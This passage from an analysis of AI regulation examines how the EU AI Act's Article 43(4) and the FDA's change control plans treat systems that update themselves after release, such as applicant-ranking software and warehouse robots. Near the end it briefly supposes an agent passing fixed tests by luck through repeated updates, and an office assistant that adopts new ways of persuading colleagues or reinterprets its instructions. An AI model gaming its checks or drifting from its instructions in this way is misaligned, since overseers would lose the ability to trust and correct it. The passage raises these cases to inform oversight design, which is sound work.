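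For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. According to CERRE, the change must also stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 43(4) will therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

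A program that ranks job applicants is a better example here than one that finds routes for goods, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The program might reanalyse old applications overnight and change how much weight it gives to experience. CERRE discusses a similar case in which a personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. The data and code stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE says it is unclear whether this would be a substantial modification and calls for guidance, which the EU's AI Office was preparing in June 2026.

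CERRE's examples of learning after release involve users or feedback from the surroundings. The Act refers only to systems that "continue to learn" and does not require them to learn from new data. Its wording therefore seems broad enough to cover a program that replays old records, though the guidance may settle the question.

Even a planned change to one program can cause problems in another that depends on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates patients' risks before surgery and another uses the estimates to set its alarms. An update to the first program may follow its approved plan and make its estimates more accurate, but the alarms may then work less well because the second program was tested with the old estimates.

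### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, described in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can choose to include a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

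In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA (2024) says it will consider changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ between hospitals or patients. Updates may be rare or continuous. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and suggests setting boundaries for automatic updates. A significant change outside the plan will probably need new authorisation.

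At a January 2025 webinar, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging device that highlights possible cancers. The device's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. But changing the dose of the drug used with the device does need one, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

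### Whether an overnight update can be specified in advance

A manufacturer could try to specify an overnight update by describing the procedure, the resulting policy or the limits every resulting policy must stay within. The procedure is easy to describe because the manufacturer already has the program. But the AI Act also requires documentation of changes in performance, and the FDA asks for the characteristics of the modified device. The manufacturer can't determine these from the code without running it on the agent's stored data.

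The manufacturer can specify the resulting policy only if it already has the record the agent will use. It could then run the computation itself and submit the improved policy for approval. This isn't possible for a robot that will collect most of its record in a customer's building.

Limits are more practical. The manufacturer could let the warehouse robot combine aisles into new routes, but not enter marked areas or exceed the speed used in testing. The robot would adopt a new route only if the route passed a fixed set of tests, and would otherwise keep the old one. Nobody would need to predict the route, just as the FDA's example doesn't specify the new weights of the imaging software. A medical device with similarly narrow limits could plausibly meet the FDA's conditions, even if its updates used no new data.

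The FDA wants test data to be independent of training data. An agent working alone overnight can't collect new test data, so the manufacturer would have to store test cases in a part of the device that the update procedure can't read. It would also have to replace them from time to time, because an agent that tries enough updates will eventually find one that passes by luck.

Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general language agent. An office assistant that reworks its notes every night might improve its filing, adopt a new way of persuading colleagues or reinterpret its instructions. Its developer could allow only the changes to filing, but the assistant would then lose much of the flexibility that makes a general agent useful. A plan that allowed it to "become more helpful" would cover all these changes, but would be neither specific nor verifiable.
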